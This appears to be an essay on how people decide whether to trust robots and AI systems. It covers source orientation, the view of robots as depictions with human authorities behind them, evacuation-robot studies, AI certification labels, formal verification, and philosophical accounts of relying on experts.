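Hiring a crowd to follow a robot would be expensive for its maker, but a crowd may form anyway. Once one visitor follows the robot, each person who joins sees a longer line of followers, even if nobody in the line had any reason to think that the robot was going the right way. One person who works in the building and walks confidently towards a door is better evidence of the right route than the whole line.

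## Whether people consider who built the system

Visitors can see an employee walking confidently towards a door, but the people who built a robot are usually somewhere else, and a visitor may never think of them. Overlooking them could lead the visitor to misjudge the robot. Suppose nine in ten of one maker's guide robots are reliable, but only half of another maker's are. A reliable robot takes a wrong turn on 5% of its trips and an unreliable one on 50%. A visitor who sees a robot take one wrong turn should lower the chance that it is reliable from 90% to 47% if it came from the first maker, and from 50% to 9% if it came from the second. Two visitors could therefore see the same mistake and reasonably disagree about whether to keep following the robot.

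Whether people reason like this depends partly on whom they take to be speaking (their source orientation). The residents of Hawaii who read the false missile alert presumably thought it came from the state and didn't think about who had made their phones. But a robot that turns its head and says "this way" seems to be giving its own directions.

A visitor can also think about the builder without regarding the builder as the speaker. They might blame the manufacturer for a wrong turn, or follow the robot because they know the manufacturer tests its products carefully. In either case, they might still feel that they were dealing with the robot.

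### The machine as the speaker

In their 1996 book on the "media equation", Reeves and Nass argued that people apply the rules of human conversation to computers and other devices. They wrote that "all people automatically and unconsciously respond socially and naturally to media". On this view, people hardly consider the programmer, just as television news viewers respond to the newsreader and forget the scriptwriter.

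Small changes to a machine can change how people respond to it. In a 1997 experiment by Nass, Moon and Green, a computer taught people facts in a male or a female voice. People who heard the male voice said the computer knew more about technology than about romance, while people who heard the female voice said the reverse. Nass (1996) set out to show that two minimal cues, a shared identity and dependence on each other's work, would make people respond to a computer as a teammate.

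However, people might respond socially to a computer because they have a person in mind. The participants who heard a male voice may have imagined a man who had written or recorded the lessons, and applied their stereotype of men to him. Sundar and Nass (2000), in *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*, ran two experiments to decide between these explanations. In the first, everybody had the same interaction with a computer, but the researchers told some participants that they were dealing with the computer and others that they were dealing with the software's programmer. The second experiment concerned an unseen person in another room.

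Sundar and Nass found that people's social responses differed depending on whether they were told they were dealing with the programmer. They took this as evidence that people normally respond to the computer itself, since being told this should change nothing if people always have the programmer in mind.

The experiment is good evidence against the claim that everyone thinks of the programmer, but it leaves open how many people do. Suppose people rate programmers at 6 for friendliness and computers at 5, and that 40% of those who hear only about a computer think of its programmer anyway. The group that hears only about a computer will average 5.4, and the group that hears about the programmer will average 6. The experimenter will find a difference even though 40% of the first group had the programmer in mind.

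The instruction was also strange, because programmers finish their work before anyone uses the software. A participant who was told they were interacting with a programmer may have pictured somebody typing replies, which is different from knowing which company wrote the program.

In the experiments, people also responded differently to the same computer behavior depending on who they believed was behind the computer, which fits less well with the media equation. People may rarely think of the builder unprompted but still take it into account when someone mentions it.

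### Robots as characters with people behind them

In *Social robots as depictions of social agents*, Clark and Fischer (2023) argue that people treat a robot as they treat a puppet or a ventriloquist's dummy, as an object that depicts a character. They use this to explain why people greet robots, talk to them and feel sorry for them while knowing that they are machines.

Their account distinguishes the raw object, the object as a depiction and the character that people imagine. In an evacuation robot, the raw object is plastic, motors and sensors. Some of its parts serve as depictions, such as two jointed tubes that people see as pointing arms. The character is a guide who knows the way out. People can switch quickly between these perspectives. A visitor may wonder what the guide is trying to tell them, and a moment later whether the battery is flat.

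In 1964, the ventriloquist Edgar Bergen had his dummy, Charlie McCarthy, ask Bergen's daughter Candice to go dancing. She said it was a great idea, although she knew her father was controlling the dummy. Clark and Fischer say that she engaged with the character while appreciating how her father produced it. Engagement requires some appreciation, but people can appreciate a depiction without engaging with it, like a theatregoer who only judges the acting.

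Clark and Fischer hold that people also recognise what they call authorities, because somebody has to be responsible for a depiction. A robot's authorities are its designers, makers and owners. There can be several, just as the audience at *Hamlet* credits Shakespeare with the words, the actors with the acting and the theatre company with the staging. If an evacuation robot leads someone to a blocked door, the fault may lie with the programmer who wrote the route-finding software, the manufacturer who supplied a poor sensor or the building manager who had furniture put there without updating the map.

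### Evidence that people look past the character

Clark and Fischer describe three Danish adults meeting Smooth, an English-speaking robot that was serving water. When the robot said "Cheers!", one of them raised her glass and answered "Cheers". She then tilted her head towards her companions and spoke to them in Danish while still smiling at the robot, which would have been rude in front of a person. Another walked around the robot to see what it was carrying, and the third stood back and watched it from the corner of his eye.

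If people responded to robots automatically, their responses should not differ this much. Clark and Fischer also cite studies in which 97% of people returned a greeting from a humanoid robot that offered to shake hands, 78% from the robot Smooth in a concert hall lobby, and 40% from a robotic wheelchair. These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because both the robots and the people varied, and an automatic response could easily be stronger to a humanoid than to a wheelchair.

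A study of a robot receptionist avoids part of this problem because everyone met the same machine. Visitors to a university building typed messages to the robot. About half greeted it first, and the rest went straight to their question. Those who greeted it were also more polite, made more small talk and disclosed more about themselves. Some people apparently treated the robot as a character, while others used it in a way the researchers compared to using an information kiosk.

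None of this shows that people think about the builder. Someone who treats a robot as a kiosk may know no more about who made it than someone who greets it. In an online forum for owners of Aibo, Sony's robot dog, 75% of the postings contained words such as "battery", "camera" or "computer", though owners also wrote of caring about their dogs. The owners clearly knew that Aibo was a machine, but they could worry about its battery without thinking about Sony.

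In another study, 90 children and teenagers spent 15 minutes with a humanoid robot called Robovie and then answered questions about it. Sixty per cent said that it had feelings, and 89% said that a person could sell it. Selling something implies that it has an owner, so most participants would presumably have agreed that Robovie had one. But the researchers raised the subject of selling it, so we can't tell from the answers whether anyone had thought about an owner while interacting with it.

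Clark and Fischer note that people occasionally suspect a robot has a hidden operator, and that they are often right, because many experimenters secretly control the robot's speech and movements. Hidden researchers steered both the robot in the 2016 corridor experiment and the one at the Harvard dormitories. A volunteer in the corridor who guessed this would have had a good reason to follow the robot despite its earlier mistakes, since a researcher who had planned the experiment would know where the exits were. It would be a mistake to count that volunteer as over-trusting a robot, because they would have been relying on a person.

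### The comparison with an employee

Clark and Fischer explain a robot's relation to its authorities by comparing the robot to an employee. Suppose Goldberg's Bakery hires Susan to serve customers. She acts on her own authority at home but on the bakery's at work, within limits set by her contract. If she cheats a customer, the customer will blame her but hold the bakery legally responsible. In Anglo-American law, the bakery is the principal and Susan is its agent. Clark and Fischer call her a "rep-agent", short for an agent who represents a principal, because "agent" can also mean anyone who acts.

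Clark and Fischer suggest that people see most social robots as rep-agents. If a robot that teaches mathematics makes errors, a student may blame the robot but hold the school or the robotics company responsible, and they cite a 2020 study by Belanche and colleagues as evidence for this. If the humanoid robot Asimo accidentally dents somebody's car, the owner will seek damages from the people in charge of Asimo.

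The comparison also explains why people expect only certain things of a robot. People don't ask a bakery's server for legal advice, and Clark and Fischer say that people assume a robot mathematics tutor knows mathematics and not history. If so, people should trust a robot more within its job than outside it. A visitor had little reason to follow the corridor robot in a fire if they thought its job was to find meeting rooms, but more reason if they thought its job was to evacuate the building.

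People can also trust someone because of who employs them. A customer with a nut allergy might believe Susan, a bakery employee, when she says a cake is safe, because the bakery has probably trained her and would be in serious trouble if she were wrong. Similarly, a robot's maker has a reason to test the robot if it expects to pay for harm caused by wrong directions.

But people can believe that somebody would be responsible for a mistake without believing that a mistake is unlikely. Most of Clark and Fischer's examples concern what happens after something has gone wrong, when there is time to ask who should pay, whereas a visitor in a smoky corridor has to decide beforehand whether to follow the guidance. Knowing who is responsible makes the risk more acceptable to the car's owner, who can recover the cost of the dent, but it helps a visitor who may die in a dead end much less, even if their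 family could sue.

The employee comparison also works less well when people don't know who the principal is. Susan's customers can read the bakery's name over the door. Clark and Fischer acknowledge that a robot's controls are hidden, so sophisticated users may think of the programmers and the manufacturer while others have no idea who is in charge. Those others cannot use the builder's record to decide whether to trust the robot, even if they are sure that somebody is responsible for it.

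People can also be wrong about a human representative's connections. Clark once phoned a fully booked hotel in Long Beach, California, and asked the woman who answered to recommend another nearby. She told him she was in Rapid City, South Dakota. She could presumably see the hotel's bookings, so she was a good source about its rooms, but she did not know the neighbourhood. Similarly, a robot in an office corridor may carry the building owner's logo even though a contractor programmed it without ever visiting the building. Clark discovered his mistake only because the woman corrected him, and a robot will do that only if someone has designed it to.

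### Objections to the depiction account

More than two dozen commentaries appeared with Clark and Fischer's article. Some critics denied that people treat robots as depictions. They argued that when people meet something that moves and talks, they interact with it as a real social agent with a mind, and that the tendency to see human qualities in things explains their behaviour better than pretence does. *On depicting social agents*, Clark and Fischer's (2023) reply, discusses how real the agents are, why people attribute human traits to robots, and how people experience robots and communicate with them.

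This disagreement matters less for trust than one might expect, because people who only pretend that a robot has a mind can still follow it in an emergency. Clark and Fischer point out that a robot's character can do real things. When somebody kicks a ball back and forth with Asimo, the ball really moves. Similarly, an evacuation robot may depict an imaginary guide, but the exit it points to is real.

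People can expect too much of a robot when they consider only the robot and not who built it. Clark and Fischer report that the more kinds of complicated instruction a robot produces, the more kinds people expect it to understand. This would be a sensible inference about a person, because people who can give complicated instructions can nearly always follow them. But a manufacturer can record a complicated sentence and put it in a robot that understands nothing. A user who remembered that somebody had written the robot's lines would be less likely to make this mistake.

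Fischer has since published *Why overtrust in social robots is inevitable* in the journal Pragmatics and Society in October 2026. In the same issue, she and Bracha Nir introduced the subject in *The pragmatics of trusting (artificial) others*. The idea that robots are depictions does not imply that over-trust is inevitable, because people who can step back from the character and ask who made the robot have a chance to correct their first impression, although they may not take it.

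The receptionist study suggests a way to test how much it matters whether people step back from a robot's character to think about its builder. Researchers could note whether each person greets a robot, then tell half of them that its maker has a poor record. If engaging with the character keeps people from thinking about the builder, this news should have less effect on people who greeted the robot than on people who didn't.

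### What people say, how they rate and what they do

People may say that the builder matters to them, or rate a robot differently after learning who made it, without being any more or less likely to follow it.

People interviewed by Schlicker, Lechner and colleagues said it mattered to them whether third parties were involved in developing and testing a virtual doctor. The same people might still use one late at night without checking who made it.

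Ratings can also change while behaviour stays the same. Suppose people follow a robot whenever their trust in it is above 40 on a 100-point scale, and they rate a robot from a well-known maker at 80 and an identical one from an unknown maker at 60. They follow both robots. If both then take a wrong turn that lowers trust by 30 points, people still follow the first, at 50, but abandon the second, at 30. The change would be less abrupt in practice because people differ, but an experimenter who tested only robots that worked well might wrongly conclude that the builder has no effect on behaviour.

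Several experiments described earlier suggest that the apparent source of guidance can affect what people do, but none isolates the effect of who built the system. Zonca, Folsø and Sciutti varied what kind of partner participants thought they had, but participants learned nothing about who had built the robot. At the Harvard dormitories, the name Robot Grub was only one part of the disguise, and the fictional company had no track record for residents to consider. At most, residents responded to the apparent involvement of a business. In Wang and colleagues' study of the healthcare robot, some participants suspected that somebody had altered its information, but they mainly had in mind a person who had changed its settings at home.

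Sundar and Nass kept the interaction identical and changed only what people believed about its source, so theirs is the cleanest comparison of the four. However, they studied social responses to a computer, and a person can be more polite to a programmer than to a computer without being more willing to follow the programmer's guidance in an emergency.

A better experiment would use one robot, change only what people hear about its maker and count how many follow it. Even then, people might follow a famous company's robot because they think the company is more competent, less likely to deceive them or better able to pay compensation. Researchers could separate competence from motive by telling some participants that the maker has designed evacuation systems for 20 years, and others that it earns money by leading visitors past particular shops. The second maker's robot might navigate well but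 still be a poor guide to the nearest exit.

The researchers would also have to be careful about how they mentioned the maker. Participants who read a paragraph about the manufacturer in a questionnaire can guess that it is supposed to matter. In a real building, the name might be on a small plate at the back of the robot. Many people in the corridor experiment said they had not noticed a lit exit sign, so they would probably have missed such a plate too.

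### Builders in an emergency

None of these comparisons put people in an emergency. The corridor experiments did, but they never varied who built the robot. All the volunteers in 2016 met a university's robot in a university study, so we can't tell how many would have followed it if it had belonged to an unknown company.

Researchers could repeat the corridor experiment and tell half of the volunteers that the city's fire service had developed the robot, and the other half that it was a student's class project. If 95% followed the fire service's robot, about the rate in the later alarms at Penn State, and 85% followed the student's, the researchers would need about 140 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, many more than the 42 who took part in 2016. With so many people following, a more impressive builder could hardly raise the rate. A test in which the robot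 pointed to the dark, blocked room would be more informative, because only two of the six people who faced that room in 2016 followed the robot's directions, so the builder's name could raise or lower the rate.

The result is hard to predict. People who have just opened a door and found smoke have little time to wonder who programmed a robot, and if Reeves and Nass are right, they will respond to the robot itself. But people can form an opinion of the builder beforehand. The crew of the Boeing over Überlingen did not have to consider who had designed TCAS when it issued the instruction to descend, because their training had already taught them to follow it. A volunteer who learned about the fire service's robot half an hour before the alarm might also follow it without thinking about the fire service again. To find out whether this happens, researchers would have to vary both what people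 learn about the builder and when they learn it.

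## What certification tells a user and how people respond to it

A visitor who knows nothing about a robot's builder may still have reason to follow the robot if somebody else has checked and certified it. But certifiers check only what their standard covers, which may have little to do with what a user wants to know. A certificate's value therefore depends on who wrote the standard, who did the testing, what they tested and whether anyone has checked the robot again since.

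### How a service earns a label

*Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) describes how companies earn the Digital Trust Label, which the non-profit foundation Swiss Digital Initiative developed for digital services such as chatbots.

An academic group derived the criteria from a study of users' trust in digital services, and independent experts in data protection, consumer protection and digital ethics developed them further. Service providers and auditors also took part, to make sure auditors could check each criterion. But a company that helps write a standard can argue against any criterion it expects to fail.

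The 35 criteria fall into four groups. The researchers interviewed 12 members of the public and noted whether the label's definition of each group matched what the person had in mind.

| Group | Criteria | Example of what the provider must do | Definition matched expectations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 12 | Encrypt data as it travels | 11 of 12 people |
| Data protection | 8 | Take responsibility for managing data properly | 9 of 12 |
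| Reliability | 9 | Do what is needed to keep the service running | 8 of 12 |
| Fair user interaction | 6 | Treat all users equally | 2 of 12 |

A company that wants the label requests an audit. Outside auditors discuss the scope with the company, then check the service against the criteria and report on each one. A separate committee of auditing experts reviews the report. If the service falls short, the company has to fix the problem, for instance by changing its privacy policy. The label lasts three years, with two audits during that time.

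A careful user would also want to know who pays the auditors, and whether a service loses the label as soon as it fails a later audit, because a label that is never withdrawn shows only that the service was once good enough.

### What a certificate covers

The label's example of reliability is about keeping the service running, not how often its guidance is right. A route planner that was always available but often wrong could meet that criterion. One interviewee noticed the gap and wanted an accuracy criterion, so that people would know whether an AI system was right 99% of the time or only 80%. Some interviewees worried that a label without accuracy figures could lead to "blind trust". In a larger survey by the same researchers, only 55% of people agreed that the label addressed their concerns about AI.

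Even a certificate for accuracy applies only to the conditions of the test. Suppose a certifier sends an evacuation robot down a clear, well-lit corridor 200 times, and the robot points to the right exit every time. The certificate would be accurate, but it would be little evidence of how the robot performs in a corridor full of smoke, where its cameras might not detect the doors. A visitor who takes the certificate as a general assurance shows what Lee and See call poor specificity.

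The product can also change after the test. OwnYourAI's *Certified AI System = Trustworthy?*, a company's summary of interviews with 15 AI experts and 15 lay people, reports that the experts preferred new checks whenever the system was updated, while the lay people preferred annual ones. A robot that guides people out of a building probably needs both. A faulty update could go unnoticed for most of a year if checks were only annual, and if the robot were checked only after updates, nobody would test it again when builders put up a wall across its escape route.

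### Who does the checking

A company's own staff, contractors it hires, or an independent third party can carry out an audit. Scharowski and colleagues cite arguments for and against independence. Outside auditors may not see everything they need, because companies protect trade secrets. Internal auditors have better access, but companies usually don't publish their findings, and outsiders often can't tell whether anyone acted on them.

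Interviewees strongly preferred independent auditors with no financial ties to the company being audited. This is hard to arrange if the company pays for its own audit and can choose the auditor. An auditor with a reputation for failing products may lose customers, even if nobody asks it to be lenient. Aroyo and colleagues list a willingness to be held accountable among the main criteria for trustworthiness. By that criterion, a certifier that would have to pay compensation for a careless approval deserves more trust than one that would lose nothing.

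*Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), another interview study about AI labels, found more divided opinions on whether companies should be allowed to certify themselves. One interviewee wanted something centralised, so that not everyone could make up their own label. European Union law already lets the manufacturers of many products declare for themselves that a product meets the requirements and add the CE mark. The manufacturer may have tested the product thoroughly, but a buyer who takes the mark as proof of an outside test may be mistaken.

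An official approval can also depend heavily on the manufacturer's own work. The US aviation regulator delegated much of the assessment of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing, and two of the aircraft later crashed, killing everyone on board. Delegating is practical because a manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft better than anyone outside the company. But passengers who took the approval as an independent check were relying partly on Boeing's assessment of its own aircraft.

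Companies apply for the Digital Trust Label voluntarily. The EU's AI Act sets compulsory requirements for high-risk AI systems, but the EU has deferred them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Until then, a user cannot assume that a high-risk system meets them. Scharowski and colleagues cite a survey in which people involved in AI audits favoured making audits compulsory, although 53% would do so only for high-stakes systems.

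### Why a certified product may be worse than an uncertified one

A voluntary certificate can attract the wrong applicants. A well-known maker of good robots may not bother to apply because customers already trust it, while a maker with a poor reputation has more to gain.

Suppose 100 companies make good guide robots and 100 make bad ones. Only 20 of the good companies apply for a certificate, and all of them pass. Of the bad companies, 60 apply, and the auditors catch half. There are now 50 certified companies, of which 20 (40%) make good robots. Among the 150 without a certificate, 80 (53%) make good robots. A visitor who chooses a certified robot is therefore more likely to get a bad one than a visitor who avoids them, even though the auditors passed every good company that applied and rejected half of the bad ones that did.

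Stricter auditors would solve the problem. If they caught 54 of the 60 bad applicants, 77% of certified companies would make good robots, compared with 46% of the rest. The number of certifiers matters too. One person interviewed by Scharowski and colleagues complained that there are now 20 labels for organic food. A bad robot with a 20% chance of passing any one audit has a 67% chance of getting at least one certificate if its maker applies to five certifiers who judge independently, and the maker need not disclose any rejections.

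A dishonest company can also skip the audit and invent the certifier. Amtivo's *Britain's Trust Problem* reports a survey that mixed ten real trust marks with three fictitious ones, including a "UK Plumbing Assessment Scheme". According to Amtivo, one in three people were fooled by the fake marks. Amtivo sells certification and profits if people worry about false marks, so the figure needs independent confirmation. It is plausible that people would be fooled, though, because a real plumbing scheme might well have a similar name.

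### Proof instead of testing

Testers can try only some of the situations that a system will meet. Formal verification is an attempt to cover all of them with a mathematical proof. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, explain how it might work for a robo-adviser, a program that invests people's money. Engineers first write down a property that the program should have, such as

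*for every customer x, if x is risk-averse, then the portfolio recommended to x is low-risk.*

They then express the program and the property as a logical formula, and a second program, called a solver, checks whether the formula holds for every possible customer. If it does, the property is proven. If not, the solver gives an example of a customer for whom the property fails, and the engineers can work on that case.

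Verification guarantees only the property that was proved, although Tausch and colleagues describe a verified system as guaranteed to work correctly in all real situations. A robo-adviser that put every cautious customer into the same overpriced low-risk fund would still satisfy the rule above. Engineers might prove that a guide robot never points to a door marked as locked on its map, but the robot could still point to a door that somebody had locked without updating the map.

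A developer can also exploit the difference between the property proved and what users care about, for example by proving something trivial and advertising the product as "formally verified". *Don't Trust the Process* (Paris, Moon and Guo, 2026) argues more generally that dishonest developers can exploit loopholes in technical verification, and that people may then trust the process when they shouldn't.

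Most users can't follow such a proof any better than they can follow the workings of the system, so they have to take the proof on trust, and many seem willing to. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that people understood verification seals less well than other kinds of seal but wanted them most.

### Whether labels raise trust

After the interviews, Scharowski and colleagues surveyed a sample of 302 people that matched the Swiss population in age and gender. Each person chose one low-stakes use of AI (recommending music, planning a route or comparing prices) and one high-stakes use (diagnosing illness, hiring or approving loans). They rated from 0 to 100 how much they would trust the AI in each case and how willing they would be to use it. They then learned about the Digital Trust Label and rated both systems again as if each had received the label.

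| Rating | Without label | With label | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, high stakes | 49.4 | 58.5 | +9.1 |
| Willingness to use, high stakes | 52.9 | 61.3 | +8.4 |
| Trust, low stakes | 66.7 | 73.3 | +6.6 |
| Willingness to use, low stakes | 71.5 | 76.1 | +4.6 |

All four increases were statistically significant but not large. Even with a label, people trusted the high-stakes systems less than they had trusted the low-stakes ones without one.

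The researchers conclude that the label had a stronger effect when the stakes were high, but the difference may arise because people had already rated the low-stakes systems highly, which left less room for improvement. The label raised trust by 18% of the remaining distance to 100 in the high-stakes case and by 20% in the low-stakes case.

A more basic problem is that nobody rated the systems twice without hearing about a label in between. Between the two ratings, the researchers also asked participants whether a label would make them more likely to accept an AI's decision. Seventy-one percent said yes, and some of them may then have raised their ratings to be consistent.

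Route planning counted as low-stakes, and the interviewees ranked it as the use with the least impact on their lives. They presumably had an ordinary journey in mind. Directions out of a burning building would belong at the high-impact end of the ranking, but no experiment on labels seems to have used them.

Later results conflict. Wischnewski and colleagues found that seals generally did not change people's trust in AI systems, although trust did rise among people who trusted the institution that issued the seal. That response is reasonable, because a seal from a body one doesn't trust is little reason to trust the product. Alternatively, people who trust institutions may be more trusting of anything that looks official. Either way, an average can hide these differences. If half of the participants trusted the issuer and gained eight points of trust, while the other half were suspicious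 and lost eight, the researchers would find no overall effect.

de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, found that labels worked in three experiments. A simple label increased people's belief that an AI system was competent, their emotional trust in it and their intention to use it, whether the stakes were high or low. In the first experiment, 128 people recruited through social media and direct messages saw a system either with a label or without one, which avoids the main weakness of the Swiss survey. Labels that listed principles of trustworthy AI raised trust further. The list may have told people what the auditors had supposedly checked, in which case the extra trust made sense, or people may just have been impressed by a longer label.

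Tausch and colleagues, by contrast, found that the type of assurance had almost no effect on trust in a financial adviser or on the sums invested. They asked 520 people online to imagine that they had inherited money and could let an adviser invest some of it. One group heard nothing more about their robo-adviser, a second heard that a reliable agency had certified it for unbiased processes, and a third heard that a formal proof showed it would consider their preferences. A fourth group had a certified human adviser. The researchers had expected trust and the sums invested to rise from the first group to the third. The type of assurance did affect how well people thought they understood their adviser.

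Chance could explain part of the disagreement. The Swiss label raised trust in high-stakes systems by about 0.3 standard deviations. If Tausch and colleagues divided their participants evenly, each group had 130 people. A comparison between two groups of that size would detect an effect as large as the Swiss one only about two thirds of the time.

The content of the certificates may also explain some of the difference. An investor mostly wants to know whether the adviser will make money, and neither unbiased processes nor attention to the investor's preferences guarantees that. de Almeida and colleagues used a general label for trustworthy AI, and people could assume it covered whatever mattered to them. If this is the reason, vague labels raise trust more than precise ones, which is worrying because a precise label is more useful to a careful reader.

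Tausch and colleagues mention another explanation, a tipping point above which people already trust a product so much that a label adds nothing. The Swiss results do not fit this very well. Trust in the low-stakes systems started at 67 out of 100 and still rose, so the tipping point would have to be above 67.

### What people say about labels and what they do

People often say that certification matters to them. In the Swiss survey, 81% said they would rather use an AI system with a label than one without. Tausch and colleagues cite survey data in which about 71% of investors who had used robo-advisers called certification very important in choosing a financial adviser. Yet the participants in their own study hardly responded to certification. Someone asked directly about certification will probably call it a good thing, but may barely notice it when choosing how much to invest.

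These people risked nothing, because the investments, loans and diagnoses were all imaginary. Scharowski and colleagues cite earlier researchers who proposed that people behave in real life much as they do in such scenarios. The evacuation experiments give reason to doubt this, because a robot's earlier failure made people much less likely to follow it on a screen but not in a real corridor. A label's effect might similarly be larger or smaller in real life than in these scenarios.

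### How people read a missing label

Most products have no label, so a label's usefulness also depends on what people conclude when there isn't one. In the experiments by de Almeida and colleagues, people who saw a labelled AI system trusted unlabelled systems less. Whether they were right depends on why the label was missing. A company may have failed the audit, but it may also never have applied or still be waiting for the result.

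Pfeuffer (2026) considers this ambiguity a weakness of labels that a product either has or lacks, and tested a label with three levels in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*. She showed 100 people in Germany and Austria pictures of fictitious smart fridges and voice assistants. Some had a traffic-light label showing high (green), intermediate (yellow) or low (red) trustworthiness by the European Commission's criteria, and others had no label. Trust, acceptance and intention to use all rose from red to yellow to green. People also said they would pay more for a product with a better label. Advertising slogans made no difference to trust, with or without a label.

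People who scored higher on a test of AI literacy trusted green products more and red products less than other participants did. Since participants rated their own abilities on this test, it may have measured confidence as well as knowledge.

Participants rated the unlabelled products about the same as those with a yellow label. Pfeuffer calls this a bias, but it was a sensible guess within the experiment, because the three colours appeared equally often and participants had no information about why some products lacked a label.

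In a shop, the same guess could be a serious mistake. Suppose companies can choose whether to show their traffic-light label, and customers assume that unlabelled products are yellow. Companies with a red label will then hide it so that customers take their products for yellow. Companies with a green label will show it, and those with a yellow label will have no reason to prefer either. The unlabelled products will therefore be a mixture of yellow and red, which is worse on average than customers assume.

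If customers realised this, they would lower their opinion of unlabelled products to somewhere between yellow and red. Companies with a yellow light would then gain by showing it, leaving only the red products without a label. Customers could then treat a missing label as a warning, but only if every company had been assessed. In practice, many good products may be unlabelled because an audit costs too much. If a rule required every company to display its result, customers would not have to work out why a label was missing.

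### Whether labels help people tell good systems from bad

A label helps people choose only if good systems are more likely than bad ones to have it and people pay attention to it. Most of these experiments tested only whether people pay attention. Pfeuffer assigned label colours at random to products that did not exist, and deliberately gave no rule for which products deserved green. Her participants understood the label correctly, but they would have trusted a bad fridge with a green light just as much as a good one. Researchers who report that a label raised trust have therefore not shown that people's trust was better calibrated.

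*Certified But Imperfect*, another of OwnYourAI's summaries, describes an online experiment in which 644 people used AI systems that differed in reliability to identify bacterial infestations. Before they started, people trusted a certified system more than an uncertified one (3.53 against 3.19) and were slightly less vigilant with it (3.67 against 3.87). After they had used the system, its reliability had the strongest influence on both trust and vigilance, and certification no longer had a direct effect on either.

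Tausch and colleagues saw something similar when they told participants, who had already decided how much to invest, that their investment had succeeded or failed. This news changed trust much more than the certificate or the proof had. But one investment is poor evidence about an adviser, because the result also depends on luck and market conditions. A customer might learn more from a competent audit of the adviser's past recommendations. People seem to give too much weight to their own experience, much as the owners of the feeding robot cared more about their own three weeks with it than about other customers' reviews.

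According to OwnYourAI's summary, a certified system that performed badly also appeared to fall further short of people's expectations than an uncertified one did, which reduced their trust in it. This reaction may be reasonable. A certified system's unreliability is also evidence about the certifier, so people may be right to give the certifier's other certificates less weight. But if the system was certified only for protecting their data, its mistakes with bacteria are not evidence that the certifier did a poor job.

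The summary's most encouraging result is that people followed correct advice more often when the system was certified, especially if the system was unreliable. But this would also happen if the certificate led people to follow all advice more often. Suppose a system gives 100 pieces of advice, of which 60 are correct, and a certificate raises the share that people follow from 50% to 70% for correct and wrong advice alike. They will follow 42 pieces of correct advice instead of 30, and 28 pieces of wrong advice instead of 20.

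*The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), an experiment on telling people how good an AI lie detector is, points out that computing researchers usually treat over-reliance as excessive trust and don't compare people's use of a system with the best possible use. In the example, the certificate helps people who would be right half the time on every question on their own. It makes decisions worse for people who would be right 80% of the time, even though they follow correct advice more often than before.

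## When following the guidance is reasonable

People who follow a certified machine's guidance usually can't repeat the tests behind its certificate, but that alone doesn't make them unreasonable. It is reasonable to believe that smoking causes lung cancer, though hardly anyone has checked this for themselves. Philosophers have long argued about when people may accept something on another person's word, and much of what they say also applies to machines that other people have built and tested.

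### Relying on people who know more

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, describes a layperson who believes something because an expert does. The layperson has no evidence for the claim itself, but has good reasons to think the expert has good reasons for believing it. Hardwig argues this is enough to make the layperson's belief rational. Otherwise people would become less rational as their society learned more, since nobody could keep up with all the evidence.

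Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig's main example is a physics article with 99 authors, who examined 2.5 million pictures to find 47 events of the kind they wanted. Many of them would not have known how the team arrived at a particular number in the article. Similarly, an engineer who writes the route-finding software for an evacuation robot probably has to rely on a supplier's figures for the sensors.

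Hardwig concludes that "rationality sometimes consists in refusing to think for oneself". A patient who diagnoses themselves after a little reading about their symptoms will usually do worse than the doctor. Laypeople may raise objections, but only someone with the expert's training can tell whether they are any good. However, laypeople can reasonably refuse to defer if they doubt the expert as a person, for instance because they think the expert is lying, has a stake in the outcome or is covering for colleagues.

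A visitor who follows a certified robot trusts the building's manager, who trusts the certifier, who trusts the engineers who ran the tests. Hardwig points out that a chain of trust like this has to end with somebody who has the evidence. If nobody tested the robot in smoke, everyone in the chain may be honest and the visitor may be reasonable, but there is no good evidence that the robot can find an exit in a fire.

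Hardwig also holds that the layperson's reasons are evidence about the expert and not about the claim, because the case for a claim gets no stronger when a layperson hears that an expert has evidence for it. Almassi rejects this in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*. Almassi's view is more useful for deciding which way to walk, because a visitor who learns that the robot passed its smoke tests should be more confident that the exit it points to is safe, even though the robot itself hasn't improved. But Hardwig is right that the certificate only reports the test results and isn't an additional test.

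### Choosing between sources that disagree

Hardwig says that laypeople whose experts disagree must suspend belief or, if they can't, settle the matter on some basis that isn't rational. A visitor in a smoky corridor cannot wait for the experts to agree, because standing still may be the most dangerous choice.

Goldman (2001) is more hopeful in *Experts*. He lists five kinds of evidence that a novice can use to choose between rival experts, such as opposing witnesses at a trial. In the corridor, the novice has to choose between the robot and the exit sign.

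| Goldman's kind of evidence | What it might be for an evacuation robot |
|---|---|
| The arguments each expert gives | The robot explains why it is avoiding the nearer door |
| Agreement from other experts | A fire warden points the same way |
| Appraisals by other experts, including credentials | A fire authority has certified the robot for evacuations |
| Interests and biases | The robot's maker paid for the tests |
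| Track record | The robot led people out safely in earlier drills |

Goldman thinks the track record may be the best of these. Someone who isn't an expert can still judge an expert's record, because many claims become easy to check later. Few people today could work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will see whether there is one. Similarly, a visitor may not know in advance which exit is safe, but everybody who took part in a fire drill knows whether the robot led them outside.

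Learning more about a source can also be a reason to stop trusting it. Goldman imagines someone in a parked car with their eyes closed, listening to a bystander describe the passing traffic. The descriptions are believable until the listener opens their eyes and sees that the bystander is wearing a blindfold. A visitor who learned that the robot's cameras couldn't see through smoke would have a similar reason to stop trusting its guidance.

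*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* challenges Goldman's approach of judging how reliable the experts are, but accepts that novices have little hope of settling the question themselves.

Nobody can check all five kinds of evidence while an alarm is sounding. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) suggest in *Epistemic Vigilance* that people usually don't have to. They compare trusting what others say to walking down a crowded street. Pedestrians trust one another not to collide, but they keep a half-conscious watch on where others are going and pay more attention when somebody behaves oddly. On this view, vigilance is compatible with trust and opposed only to blind trust.

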